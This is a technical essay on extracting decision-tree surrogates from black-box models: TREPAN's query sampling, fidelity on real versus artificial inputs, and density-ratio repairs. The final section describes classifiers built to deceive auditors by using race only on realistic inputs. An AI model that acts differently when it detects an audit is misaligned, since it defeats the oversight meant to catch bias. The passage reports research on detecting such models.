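Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with the same sample size and number of simulations. At a correlation of 0.9, their forest also inflated the scores of x₁ and x₂, but their neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. The network's average squared error was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had apparently learned the linear formula almost exactly. The forest's error was 0.12. A flexible model that finds the true function can extrapolate correctly, and whether a network finds it probably depends on training details that differed between the two studies.

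The order was different on the Boston data, where the forest's scores changed least when Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations. For the neural network, the unrestricted score of one feature, access to major roads, was about 300% higher than the restricted one. For the linear model with interactions, the restriction reduced the score of a land-zoning feature from about 220, more than twice the variance of the house values (84.3), to 0.72. These comparisons suggest that no type of model is reliably safe from inflated scores. *TRIP* (2025) also finds in its own simulations that unrestricted shuffling inflates the scores of correlated features, while features independent of the rest receive similar scores from either kind of shuffling.

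Part of any such gap comes from restricted shuffling itself rather than from extrapolation. Restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds to the others, so a feature that closely tracks another scores low. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct restricted score of x₁ from the true formula rather than a fitted model. It falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, although the coefficient is 1 in both cases. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) accepts that unrestricted shuffling forces extrapolation, but objects to the restricted version because it can make important features look unimportant. On the loan form, restricted shuffling would give a, b and c scores of zero, because each is redundant given the other two.

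*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states the assumption behind the ordinary score. A model's good performance on real data carries over to shuffled data only if every shuffled combination could occur in reality. When that holds, ordinary shuffling is as sound as the restricted kind, according to the paper's analysis.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou treat an importance score as an estimate of how the world works, which they distinguish from auditing a model that is already fixed. Model extraction is such an audit. If a forest responds to x₂ in a corner of the input space with no data, a score that reflects the response is correct about the forest, and so is a surrogate that reproduces it. The answers to off-distribution queries are therefore accurate about the black box, but they do harm because a readable tree has few splits, and each split that describes the empty corners leaves one fewer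 to describe the cases the black box will receive in use.

### A tree that splits on the wrong feature

In the loan form example, suppose the black box is one of the 4,096 perfect functions. When a, b and c agree, it returns their shared answer. When they don't, it returns z, by accident of training. It never uses z for real applicants, because their a, b and c always agree.

An analyst now extracts a tree by sampling each feature independently. If each feature is 1 half the time in the real data, all 16 combinations are equally likely as queries. The three answers disagree in 12 of the 16, so 75% of the queries are impossible. Half of the queries receive the label 1, so the Gini impurity at the top of the tree is 0.5.

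We first consider a split on z. In six of the eight combinations with z = 1, the three answers disagree, so the black box returns z and the label is 1. In the other two, the answers agree and the label matches them, giving one 1 and one 0. This side therefore has seven 1s and one 0, with an impurity of 1 − (49/64 + 1/64) = 0.219. The z = 0 side has one 1 and seven 0s, so its impurity is the same and the gain is 0.5 − 0.219 = 0.281.

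A split on a puts the eight combinations with a = 1 in one branch. The two in which b and c are also 1 are labeled 1. The other six are labeled with the value of z, which gives three 1s and three 0s. The branch therefore has five 1s and three 0s, with an impurity of 1 − (25/64 + 9/64) = 0.469, and the gain is only 0.031. Splits on b and c have the same gain.

The tree learner therefore puts z at the root. Among real applicants the gains are reversed, because z is unrelated to the black box's answer and any one of the other three features determines it completely:

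| | Independent queries | Real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from splitting on z | 0.281 | 0 |
| Gain from splitting on a, b or c | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Fidelity of a one-split tree on z | 87.5% | 50% |
| Fidelity of a one-split tree on a | 62.5% | 100% |

A reader of the extracted tree would conclude that the lender decides by whether the application number is odd. For real applicants, the tree agrees with the black box no more often than a coin toss would. The tree with *a* at its root describes every real decision correctly, but an analyst who compared the two trees on fresh queries from the same sampler would reject it. Drawing more queries only brings the estimated gains closer to 0.281 and 0.031.

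Enlarging the tree by splitting on a below each side of z does not help. The majority label in all four leaves is still the value of z, so fidelity to real applicants stays at 50%. A tree that starts with z needs seven splits to match the black box on all 16 combinations, and a reader still sees z first.

The gains also show how many bad queries it takes to mislead the tree. If a share m of the queries is impossible, spread evenly over the 12 combinations, and the rest are real cases, then

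gain from z = m²/2 and gain from a = (1 − m)²/2.

The split on z scores higher when more than half the queries are impossible. With two copies of the answer instead of three, independent sampling makes exactly half the queries impossible, and the splits tie. With five copies, 94% of the queries are impossible.

Permutation importance would have avoided this error. Shuffling *z* in the real records creates no impossible applicants, because *z* is independent of the other features, so *z* correctly scores zero. Shuffling *a* makes half the records impossible and changes the black box's answer in a quarter of them, so *a* scores above zero. Sampling every feature independently breaks all the dependencies between features at once, and the resulting errors can be attributed to a feature that is independent of the others.

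The damage also depends on what the black box returns for impossible inputs. If it returned the majority of a, b and c when they disagreed, splitting on z would have zero gain and splitting on any of the other three features would have a gain of 0.125. The tree would then split on a real feature and agree with the black box on every real applicant, even though 75% of the queries would still be impossible. The analyst cannot tell from training data which of these two black boxes they have, because both make the same decision for every real applicant.

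## The TREPAN experiments

The loan form is an invented case, but a similar failure appeared in real data in 1996, when Craven tested TREPAN on six classification problems and then repeated the tests with simpler ways of drawing queries. Artificial queries improved the extracted trees on three problems and made little difference on two. On the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, trees fitted without any artificial queries agreed with the black box much better than trees fitted with them.

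### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN starts from a single leaf and keeps a queue of leaves that it could still split. Most tree learners finish one branch before they turn to the next. TREPAN always splits the leaf with the most room for improvement, so a user can stop it at any size and still have the splits that promised the most. It scores each leaf N by

reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those cases. A leaf that receives 30% of cases and is right about 90% of them scores 0.03. One that receives 10% and is right about 60% scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it first.

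Each split then follows the same steps:

1. Choose a test for the leaf by information gain, using all the cases stored there, real and artificial.
2. Create a branch for each outcome. Each new node inherits the constraints of the path above it, adds the new outcome to them, and keeps the training records that satisfy them all.
3. Estimate the marginal distributions at the new node, or reuse those of a node above.
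4. Top up the node's records to the minimum number with labelled queries that satisfy its constraints.
5. Give the node the majority label of its cases and put it in the queue, unless the cases are so uniform that a split would be pointless.

In the classification experiments, Craven set the minimum at 10,000 cases and allowed up to 31 splits. TREPAN also held back a tenth of the training records, compared the successively larger trees it had grown, and returned the one that agreed best with the network on those records.

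Off-distribution queries can therefore affect the label of a leaf, its place in the queue and the decision to stop, as well as the choice of test. If all the real cases at a node have the same label but some impossible queries have another, TREPAN treats the node as mixed and may split it further.

TREPAN's tests can also combine several features. A case passes an m-of-n test if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For example, the first test in one of the heart-disease trees is whether a patient meets at least four of ten conditions, such as a normal exercise test or no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy. A single m-of-n test can replace many ordinary splits, but it is harder to read.

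### Drawing a query that reaches the node

For a discrete feature, TREPAN's marginal is how often each value occurs in the records. For a continuous feature, TREPAN uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each of the m observed values and averages the curves. Each curve has width 1/√m, so the estimate gets sharper with more records and converges to the true marginal as m goes to infinity.

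Constraints on single features are easy to satisfy. If the path requires more than 10 years' experience, TREPAN draws experience from the part of that feature's marginal distribution above 10 and draws every other feature as before. An m-of-n test is harder because a case can pass it in many ways. TREPAN picks one of the conditions at random, favouring those more likely to hold, and enforces it. It repeats this until the query passes the test, then draws the features' values subject to those conditions.

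Craven illustrates the procedure with two features, x₁, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and x₂, which is true half the time. The path requires x₁ > 0.4 and at least one of the conditions x₁ < 0.6 and x₂ = true. Once x₁ is above 0.4, these conditions hold with probabilities 1/3 and 1/2, so TREPAN enforces the first with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. Both conditions then hold in 40% of the queries (2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3). If the features are independent, both hold in only 25% of the cases that reach the node (1/6 ÷ 2/3). The sampler therefore distorts the distribution below an m-of-n test even when the features are independent.

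### Re-estimating the marginals

Craven's TREPAN partly accounts for the dependence between features that marginals ignore. It can estimate new marginals at a node from only the training records that reach it, instead of using one global set for the whole tree. These local estimates reflect the tests on the path to the node but use fewer records, so TREPAN adopts them only when the distribution has clearly changed.

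To decide whether a node needs new marginals, TREPAN compares the records there with those at the nearest node above that has its own marginals. It uses a chi-squared test, which compares counts, for each discrete feature, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for each continuous feature. It skips features that the path already constrains. If any tested feature differs significantly, the node gets new marginals. Each extra test increases the chance of a false alarm, so TREPAN divides the overall significance level of 0.10 by the number of features it tests. With 23 features, the significance level for each test is about 0.004.

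In the table of 100 workers, this remedy works well after a split on age. None of the workers under 30 has 15 years' experience, so the new marginal for experience rules out long careers on that side of the tree. On the other side, the new marginal gives the correct 71% with long careers. But TREPAN chose the split on age using queries from the old marginals, 15% of which described impossible workers. A split on an unrelated feature would not have helped, because age and experience would still be independent in the queries on both sides.

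TREPAN needs more than one split to detect some dependencies. After a split on one of the corridor lamp's two switches, the other switch is still up half the time and the lamp is still on half the time. Neither marginal has changed, so TREPAN keeps using the old ones, and half of its queries at the node are still impossible combinations of switch and lamp states. The lamp's marginal changes only after a split on the second switch.

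The loan form shows what re-estimation can and cannot fix. Suppose the lender has 2,400 real records and TREPAN, restricted to tests on single features, adds 7,600 artificial cases to reach 10,000 at the root. Three quarters of the artificial cases are impossible, so 57% of all the cases are impossible. The irrelevant feature z becomes the best split at 50%, so TREPAN puts z at the root.

The split on z changes none of the other marginals, so TREPAN keeps them and next splits each side on one of the three copied answers, say a. In each resulting branch, all the real records have the same values of a, b and c, so the new marginals produce only possible applicants. All four leaves then get the right label, and the tree agrees with the black box on every real applicant, compared with half of them under global marginals. But z is still at the root, because re-estimation can correct the leaf labels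 but not the root test, which TREPAN has already chosen.

The remedy is also weaker in practice than in these examples. When a node has few records, only a large change in a feature's distribution is statistically significant. In the heart data, a yes/no feature that is evenly split at the root would have to shift by about 25 percentage points to trigger new marginals at a node with 30 records. An m-of-n test also separates cases less cleanly than a test on one feature. Two patients who each meet at least four of ten conditions can differ on all ten, so the features may remain strongly dependent among the patients at that node.

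### Six classification problems

The six problems differ greatly in size. The coding task is to tell whether a stretch of bacterial DNA encodes a protein, and the promoter task is to recognise promoters. In NETtalk, the black box predicts the stress on a letter in an English word, given the letters around it. In the voting problem, it predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes in 1984. The heart data are used to diagnose patients, and the telephone data to diagnose telephone lines.

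Craven used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the records and tests on the remaining tenth, ten times over. For the coding data he used four folds. The table shows the resulting number of training records, the share of the 10,000 cases at the root that must then be artificial, and the fidelity of the extracted trees on held-out real records:

| Data set | Records | Features | Classes | Training records | Artificial share at root | Fidelity |
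|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20,000 | 64 | 2 | 15,000 | 0% | 94.1% |
| Heart | 303 | 13 | 2 | 273 | 97% | 96.0% |
| NETtalk | 5,438 | 7 | 5 | 4,894 | 51% | 91.0% |
| Promoter | 468 | 57 | 2 | 421 | 96% | 89.1% |
| Telephone | 2,686 | 23 | 3 | 2,417 | 76% | 89.3% |
| Voting | 435 | 15 | 2 | 392 | 96% | 96.8% |

The shares of artificial cases are calculated from the sizes of the data sets, and would be slightly higher after setting aside a tenth of the training records for choosing the tree. They rise quickly with depth. After one even split of the telephone data, about 1,200 records reach each side, and 88% of the cases there are artificial. Even for the coding data, about a quarter of the cases are artificial at that depth.

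### What happens with simpler queries

To find out which parts of the query generator matter, Craven compared the full algorithm on every data set with three variants that each changed or removed one part. He plotted the fidelity of the trees as they grew to 31 splits.

One variant estimated the marginals once, from all the training records, instead of at each node. Its curves were almost indistinguishable from those of the full algorithm on all six problems. Craven suggests that the node-by-node marginals may have been no closer to the real distribution, or that a closer match may not help extraction. He kept the node-by-node marginals because they took little computation and never made the trees worse.

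The other variants made more difference. One drew queries uniformly over all possible inputs, and the other used no artificial queries, only the training records with the network's labels:

| Data set | Uniform queries | No artificial queries |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | No clear loss | Little difference |
| Heart | Worse | Worse |
| NETtalk | Worse | Worse |
| Promoter | No clear loss | Worse |
| Telephone | Much worse | Better |
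| Voting | No clear loss | Little difference |

Uniform sampling hurt TREPAN's results most on the telephone data. According to Craven, with uniform queries TREPAN refined the tree in parts of the input space where few real cases occur. On the promoter data, the choice of sampler probably mattered little because the four DNA letters are about equally common in these bacteria, so uniform queries would have been much like queries drawn from the marginals.

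Without artificial queries, the trees for the heart and promoter data ran out of records before reaching 31 splits, and their fidelity often fell as they grew. On NETtalk, fidelity kept rising with tree size but stayed below that of the full algorithm. The coding data have so many training records that extra queries could add little.

In Craven's experiments, queries drawn from marginal distributions clearly helped on three of the six problems, whereas Bastani and colleagues found that artificial queries helped on every problem they tried.

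### The telephone faults

The telephone data describe faults on local loops, the lines that connect customers to the network. Each of the 2,686 records has 10 discrete and 13 continuous features and belongs to one of three classes.

Of the six problems, only this one used an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, as the black box. Each ensemble had 20 neural networks, which a program called Addemup built from the rules of an existing expert system, a hand-written program for the same diagnosis. Addemup translated the rules into networks, then trained the networks while changing their structure by a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. The ensembles averaged 942 units and 10,839 adjustable parameters.

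The diagnosis was difficult even for these ensembles, which identified 65.3% of unseen faults correctly. The extraction looked successful by this measure, because TREPAN's trees identified 63.3% correctly, compared with 60.7% for trees that C4.5 learned directly from the records.

Fidelity, by contrast, was higher without artificial queries. The trees agreed with the ensembles on 89.3% of held-out records with artificial queries and, Craven reports, on over 95% without them. Across the 2,686 records, this reduces the number of disagreements from about 287 to fewer than 135. The standard error of the 89.3% figure is about 0.6 percentage points, so the choice of test records cannot plausibly explain the gap.

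A difference in tree size is also an unlikely cause. The trees extracted with queries averaged 9.5 splits, but Craven found that larger trees were not appreciably more faithful.

Craven attributes the loss to the instance model. Independent sampling ignores the many known dependencies among the features of the telephone data, which he says produces misleading samples. He proposed using knowledge of these dependencies in future work, for example with a Bayesian network, but did not test a better instance model.

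### Does lost dependence explain the result?

The order of the three results on the telephone data supports Craven's explanation. Uniform queries, which preserve neither the marginals nor the dependence between features, gave the worst trees. Queries drawn from the marginals, which lack only the dependence, gave better trees. The real records preserve both and gave the best trees, even though there were far fewer of them.

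The result may also help explain why re-estimating the marginals made no difference. If lost dependence caused the damage, a closer match to the real distribution would have helped, at least on the telephone data. In that case, the marginals re-estimated at each node must have recovered too little of the dependence, which is the first of Craven's two possible reasons.

But a large share of artificial queries is not enough to harm the trees. At the root, that share was higher for the heart data (97%) and the voting data (96%) than for the telephone data (about 76%), yet queries improved the heart trees and made little difference to the voting trees.

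We also can't explain the voting result by supposing that the votes were independent. Members of the same party tend to vote alike, so independent sampling should produce many voting records that would be unusual for real members. Suppose there are two equally large parties that disagree on 15 votes, and each member follows the party line four times in five. Fewer than 2% of members would then split their votes eight to seven between the two party lines, compared with 39% of independently sampled queries.

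The black box's answers about these strange members were probably harmless. A network that predicts party from votes may do something close to counting them, and a count gives a sensible answer for any combination of votes. One of the trees that Craven extracted begins with such a count, classing as a Democrat anyone who meets at least three of six conditions on individual votes. The loan model that returns the majority of a, b and c is harmless for the same reason. For both models, the same rule explains the answers to real and artificial cases.

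NETtalk is further evidence that dependence alone need not do harm. Letters in English words depend heavily on their neighbours, and a word that has ended can't have another letter two places later. Independent sampling ignores these dependencies, but the queries still improved the trees.

An earlier version of TREPAN allows a rough check on the quantity of queries. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used global marginals, a minimum of 1,000 cases per node and at most 15 splits. Raising the minimum to 10,000 for the thesis greatly increased the share of artificial cases at the root on the three smaller data sets, but fidelity rose as well:

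| Data set | Artificial share, earlier version | Artificial share, thesis | Fidelity, earlier version | Fidelity, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 73% | 97% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Promoter | 58% | 96% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Voting | 61% | 96% | 95.9% | 96.8% |

The larger trees and several changes to how TREPAN chooses tests could also have produced these gains. At most, the comparison suggests that more independent queries did no serious harm on these three problems. Craven and Shavlik did not use the telephone data.

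The outcomes probably differed because queries can both improve and harm the extracted trees. They help most when records are scarce, as in the heart data. On the telephone data, 2,417 records were already enough for trees with over 95% fidelity, so there was little to gain and any distortion showed up as a loss. Distorted queries may have harmed the heart trees too, but comparing trees built with and without queries measures only the net effect, so a larger benefit would have hidden the damage.

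The telephone problem also differed from the others in ways unrelated to dependence. It was the only one that used ensembles, which began as hand-written rules. These ensembles may have responded to unfamiliar inputs less predictably than the single networks did, so the same independent queries might have done less harm with a simpler black box.

The marginals may also have been poor. The telephone data had 13 continuous features, more than any other dataset, and the kernel's width depends only on the number of records. For 2,417 records the width is 0.02, whatever the feature's unit. Unless the features were first put on a common scale, this width could blur a feature whose values differ by hundredths and barely smooth one whose values run into the thousands. The smoothing would also turn whole numbers into fractions.

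Two further experiments would separate these explanations. Shuffling each column of the real records would produce queries with exact marginals and no dependence between features, so a large loss of fidelity could not be due to the kernel. Repeating the extraction from a single network would show how much the ensembles mattered. The more direct test would still be to give TREPAN a model of the dependencies and see whether fidelity recovers. Outsiders cannot run any of these experiments on the original problem because the telephone data are proprietary. Craven left the trees for this problem out of his appendix for the same reason, so readers can't check whether they split on irrelevant features, as the tree for the loan form does.

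### A possible second case

Another of Craven's experiments may have had the same fault. He extracted a tree from a network that other researchers had trained to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. The tree only had to match the network on whether the rate would rise or fall. Its fidelity reached about 80% after one split and then hardly improved.

Many of the network's 69 inputs were closely related, since 12 came from the exchange-rate series itself and others compared it with interest rates or currency futures. After pruning, the network kept connections to 20 inputs, some of which were still different functions of the same rate. With 1,607 training days, 84% of the cases at the root would have been artificial if the minimum was 10,000 cases, and none would have been needed if it was 1,000. Craven tried both minimums, as well as 5,000, and kept the tree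 with the highest fidelity on a validation set.

Craven gives a different explanation. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so small fluctuations switched them between a rise and a fall, and a small tree could not reproduce every switch. Simulated trading supports this explanation, because trades based on the tree earned nearly the same profits over time as trades based on the network. The tree's predictions apparently matched the network's when the predicted change was large. But the ablations covered only the six classification problems, so we do not know whether removing the artificial queries would have raised the fidelity here too.

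### Later versions of TREPAN

Several later algorithms kept TREPAN's approach to queries and changed other parts. *X-TREPAN* (Karim and Zhou, 2015) extends TREPAN to regression with several outputs and to other kinds of network, and describes topping up each node to a minimum sample in the same way. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists a method by Dancey and colleagues that uses TREPAN's sampling but builds a CART tree from the results. The survey also describes a variant by Faifer and colleagues that adds heuristics for generating artificial examples, which changes the part of TREPAN that Craven blamed.

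Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, re-examined the effect of artificial cases. On a synthetic problem based on a sine curve, the extracted trees' fidelity increased with the number of new cases. Dancey also measured the effect on real data sets, and listed case generation among the method's limitations and directions for future work. Such tests can show whether adding queries helps on a given problem, but isolating the effect of lost dependence requires comparing two instance models on the same black box with the same number of queries.

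Other work has focused on how many queries to draw. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to set the amount of training data and the number of splits. Under a PAC guarantee, a learned model's error will be below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. Craven had considered such guarantees for TREPAN and noted that they hold only if the training cases come from the actual data distribution. If the cases come from an instance model instead, the theory can at best guarantee the tree's agreement with the black box on inputs from that instance model.

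## Scoring the surrogate and detecting bad queries

A fidelity figure, like a PAC guarantee, holds only for the distribution behind it. If b is the black box, s is the surrogate and r is a distribution, the fidelity under r is

F_r = P(s(x) = b(x)), for x drawn from r.

F_p is agreement on real cases, and F_q is agreement on queries. Scoring a tree on fresh draws from the instance model estimates F_q, even if readers take the figure for F_p.

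### How far the two scores can differ

The surrogate and the black box agree on some set of inputs, and F_p and F_q are the probabilities that p and q give to that set. The largest difference that any set can show between two distributions is their total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ × the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all inputs x,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous features. Therefore

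|F_p − F_q| ≤ TV(p, q).

For the 100 workers, each of the four cells differs by 15 percentage points between real cases and independent queries, so the distance is 30 points. A surrogate that scores 95% on the queries is therefore guaranteed to score at least 65% on real workers. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, numerical integration gives a distance of 51 points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to about 43%. With five such pairs, the guaranteed minimum is at most about 23%.

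A different bound is sometimes much better. If no input is more than M times as likely under p as under q, then

1 − F_p ≤ M × (1 − F_q).

For the workers, M is 2, so 95% agreement with the black box on queries guarantees at least 90% agreement on real cases. For the loan form, M is 4. The tree that splits on z reaches the bound exactly, since it disagrees with the black box on 12.5% of queries and 50% of real applicants. For correlated normal features, the ratio p/q has no upper limit, so the bound gives no guarantee.

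Researchers still score surrogates on the queries used to fit them. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) uses LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's answers on queries near that case. LIME creates these queries, 5,000 by default, by replacing random features of the case with values from the training data. It then measures how well the simple model fits the black box's answers to those same queries. The simple model can fit those answers well and still fit poorly on real cases nearby.

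In *NeuroRule* (2026), rules distilled from a neural network's answers on synthetic data were less accurate on the original samples than rules evolved with the original data. According to the paper, this happened because the synthetic data made the rules follow the network more closely where its training data had been sparse and its decision boundaries were inaccurate.

### What held-out real records miss

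Researchers usually score the surrogate on held-out real records, so the score estimates F_p regardless of which distribution the queries came from. Craven used this test throughout, and it revealed the loss on the telephone data.

An average over real records can still hide low fidelity on a small group. Suppose a surrogate has 96% fidelity and 5% of people belong to a minority. The surrogate could agree with the black box on 99% of the majority and only 39% of the minority. A test set of 300 people would contain about 15 from the minority, and a fidelity estimate from 15 people can easily be wrong by more than 10 percentage points.

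*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested for fidelity gaps between groups in data on incomes, bar examinations, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, using two kinds of black box and four explanation methods. The gaps reached 7%, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average. Rebalancing the groups while fitting the surrogate narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them. The audit did not cover combinations of groups, such as older women, because the samples were too small.

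These gaps matter most when someone uses the surrogate to check whether the black box favours one group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error in estimating the difference between two groups' approval rates equals the difference between its average errors on the two groups, so equal errors cancel out. They propose reporting how far the worst-served group falls below the average, and the mean gap between pairs of groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses both measures.

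A single distance between p and q cannot replace scores for each group. If the distance is 30 points, a group that makes up 5% of the queries could be anywhere from 0 to 35% of real cases. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) compared synthetic data with 75,763 held-out records and found that, for rare groups, a single distance always gave a vacuous lower bound on the group's real share.

A surrogate's score on held-out records also applies only to the population they came from. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions both within that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but only 29% in the bottom tenth. Part of that drop may come from the measure, since the same error is a larger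 share of the variation where predictions vary less.

### Stating the distribution

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making the distribution of questions part of the definition of an explanation. It defines an interpretability task as a distribution μ over questions about the system, a set of permitted surrogates, and a measure of error. The best explanation is the permitted surrogate with the lowest expected error over μ.

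In model extraction, each question asks for the black box's answer on one input, so μ is r. The permitted surrogates could be all trees with at most 31 splits. If each disagreement counts as one error, the expected error is 1 − F_r. The paper requires researchers to declare μ because the choice can change which surrogate is best. Researchers can still choose a distribution that suits a favoured explanation, as the paper notes, but readers will see that they have done so.

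A drawback of restricting μ to real cases is that it can leave more surrogates tied for best. When at least one permitted surrogate answers every question correctly, removing questions can enlarge the set of tied surrogates but never shrink it. On the loan form, the one-split trees on a, on b and on c all agree with the black box on every real applicant, so no number of real records can separate them. The paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations in such a case.

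### Training a classifier to spot the queries

An analyst can also check the queries before fitting a surrogate. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a general way to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. For extraction, it works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of real records and queries, and label each one "real" or "query".
2. Shuffle them together and set some aside for testing.
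3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the records set aside.

If p and q are identical, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy will be near 50%. With n test records, the standard deviation of this accuracy is 1/(2√n), which is 2.9 points for 300 records, so an accuracy above about 55% is unlikely to be luck. However, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula implies that a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would pass that threshold only about half the time.

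The accuracy also shows how large the difference is. The best possible classifier assigns each record to whichever distribution makes it more likely, and is right with probability

(1 + TV(p, q)) / 2.

The best long-run accuracy any classifier can reach is 65% for the workers and 87.5% for the loan form. This limit rises with the distance, so a true accuracy of a means that the distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 80%, for example, implies at least 60 points. High accuracy is a warning but does not prove damage, since a black box may still give sensible outputs for impossible queries.

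An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, because the classifier may be too simple. A logistic regression that adds up a separate contribution from each feature cannot detect independent sampling. Every feature has the same distribution in both samples, so the best fit gives every record a probability of one half. The classifier must combine features, and for the corridor lamp it must combine all three. A greedy tree that stops when no split improves the fit would make no splits on that problem.

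Lopez-Paz and Oquab also use the test to detect dependence between two variables, by comparing real pairs with pairs made by shuffling one column. They note that tests designed for dependence may be more sensitive.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) argues that an accuracy test is unsuitable for small data sets because it cannot use the whole sample, and that it loses power by counting only right and wrong answers. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the classifier's probabilities, which can also be used to repair the queries.

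### From a probability to a density ratio

Let D(x) be the probability that a record x is real, when the classifier sees equal numbers of real records and queries. By Bayes' rule,

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so p(x)/q(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

If the numbers of queries and real records differ, one multiplies the result by the number of queries and divides by the number of real records. The classifier then estimates how much more often a case occurs among real records than among queries, without a separate model of either distribution. If the queries come from the marginals, averaging ln(p/q) over held-out real records also estimates the total correlation.

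Here are the correct values for the workers:

| Age and experience | Real | Queries | D | p/q | Queries left after removing impossible ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, under 15 years | 30% | 15% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 18% |
| Under 30, 15 years or more | 0% | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 or older, under 15 years | 20% | 35% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 41% |
| 30 or older, 15 years or more | 50% | 35% | 0.59 | 1.43 | 41% |

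One repair is to discard queries with a low D. This removes the impossible workers but leaves the other three groups in the wrong proportions, as the last column shows. Too high a cutoff also removes realistic queries. A cutoff at D = 0.5 would discard everyone aged 30 or older with a short career, although they are 20% of real workers.

The other repair keeps the queries and weights each one by p/q. The tree learner then sums weights instead of counting cases when it computes a node's impurity and chooses a leaf's label. In the workers' table, multiplying the query column by the weights gives back the real column. On the loan form, the impossible applicants get zero weight, so splitting on z no longer gives any gain. Applying the same weights to a score on queries gives an estimate of F_p.

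*A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) uses such weights to correct statistical analyses of synthetic data. With a good estimate of the ratio, the results approach the true population values as the samples grow, even if the model that generated the data was wrong.

### What weighting costs

Weighted queries carry less information than the same number of draws from p, because a few heavy ones dominate the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

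(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of draws from p that would give equally precise estimates. Weights of p/q average 1 over the queries, so the effective share of a large sample is 1 divided by the average squared weight. For the workers this is 70%.

For two normal features with correlation r, we can again use their sum and difference, each divided by √2. A feature with variance v among real cases and 1 among queries has an average squared weight of 1/√(v(2 − v)). The sum has v = 1 + r and the difference has v = 1 − r, and both give 1/√(1 − r²). Their product is 1/(1 − r²), so the effective share is

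1 − r².

| Correlation r | Total variation distance | Best classifier's accuracy | Effective share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 59% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 76% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 81% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 90% | 2% |

At r = 0.9, weighting leaves the equivalent of 1,900 queries out of 10,000, which may be enough. But with five independent pairs, the shares multiply to 0.19⁵, or about 0.025%. Ten thousand queries are then equivalent to two or three real cases, and the analyst would need 40 million to match 10,000 draws from p. Keeping only the queries inside all five 95% ellipses would retain far more of them, 4.5%, but in the wrong proportions.

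### When weighting fails

Weighting cannot restore a case that the sampler never draws. If a job category is missing from the training records, the marginals give it zero probability and no query will include it. Exact formulas linking continuous features cause the same problem. If the columns include height, body weight and body mass index, real records satisfy the formula but independent draws almost never do. Every query then has a weight of zero, even though each feature has the right marginal.

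A badly estimated ratio is harder to notice. A D of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a D of 0.999 gives 999, so an error of less than one percentage point in D can change a weight tenfold. The classifier must therefore give reliable probabilities as well as correct labels, often after training on only a few hundred real records. It should also never set weights for queries it was trained on, because it may have memorised them as fakes. Capping large weights makes the results more stable but pulls the weighted distribution back towards q.

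Correct weights average 1 over the queries, so an average far from 1 suggests that the estimated ratio is wrong or that the sample has missed important cases. The effective sample size is a less reliable check. If no queries fall where p/q is very large, the calculated size can look adequate when the true size is tiny.

### Filtering and weighting in practice

Tests of these repairs come mainly from LIME and similar methods for explaining single predictions. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) tested filtering on black boxes built to deceive an auditor. These models used a sensitive feature, such as race, to classify realistic inputs but not inputs that looked artificial. Saito and colleagues generated more realistic queries with a neural network, then discarded those that a second network, trained to recognise generated records,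 considered unrealistic.

They counted how often an explanation listed the sensitive feature among its top k features:

| Data set and k | Standard LIME | Realistic queries | Realistic queries, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, k = 1 | 0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| German loan applicants, k = 1 | 0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| US communities, k = 1 | 0% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| US communities, k = 10 | 9.2% | 31.3% | 84.0% |

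Filtering helped most on the communities data, which have 100 features compared with nine in each of the other datasets. It still worked there when the deceptive model had learned to recognise the new queries (83.2% at k = 10, compared with 10.8% without the filter). These figures measure the detection of a planted rule, so they don't show how much filtering would raise the fidelity of a surrogate for an honest black box.

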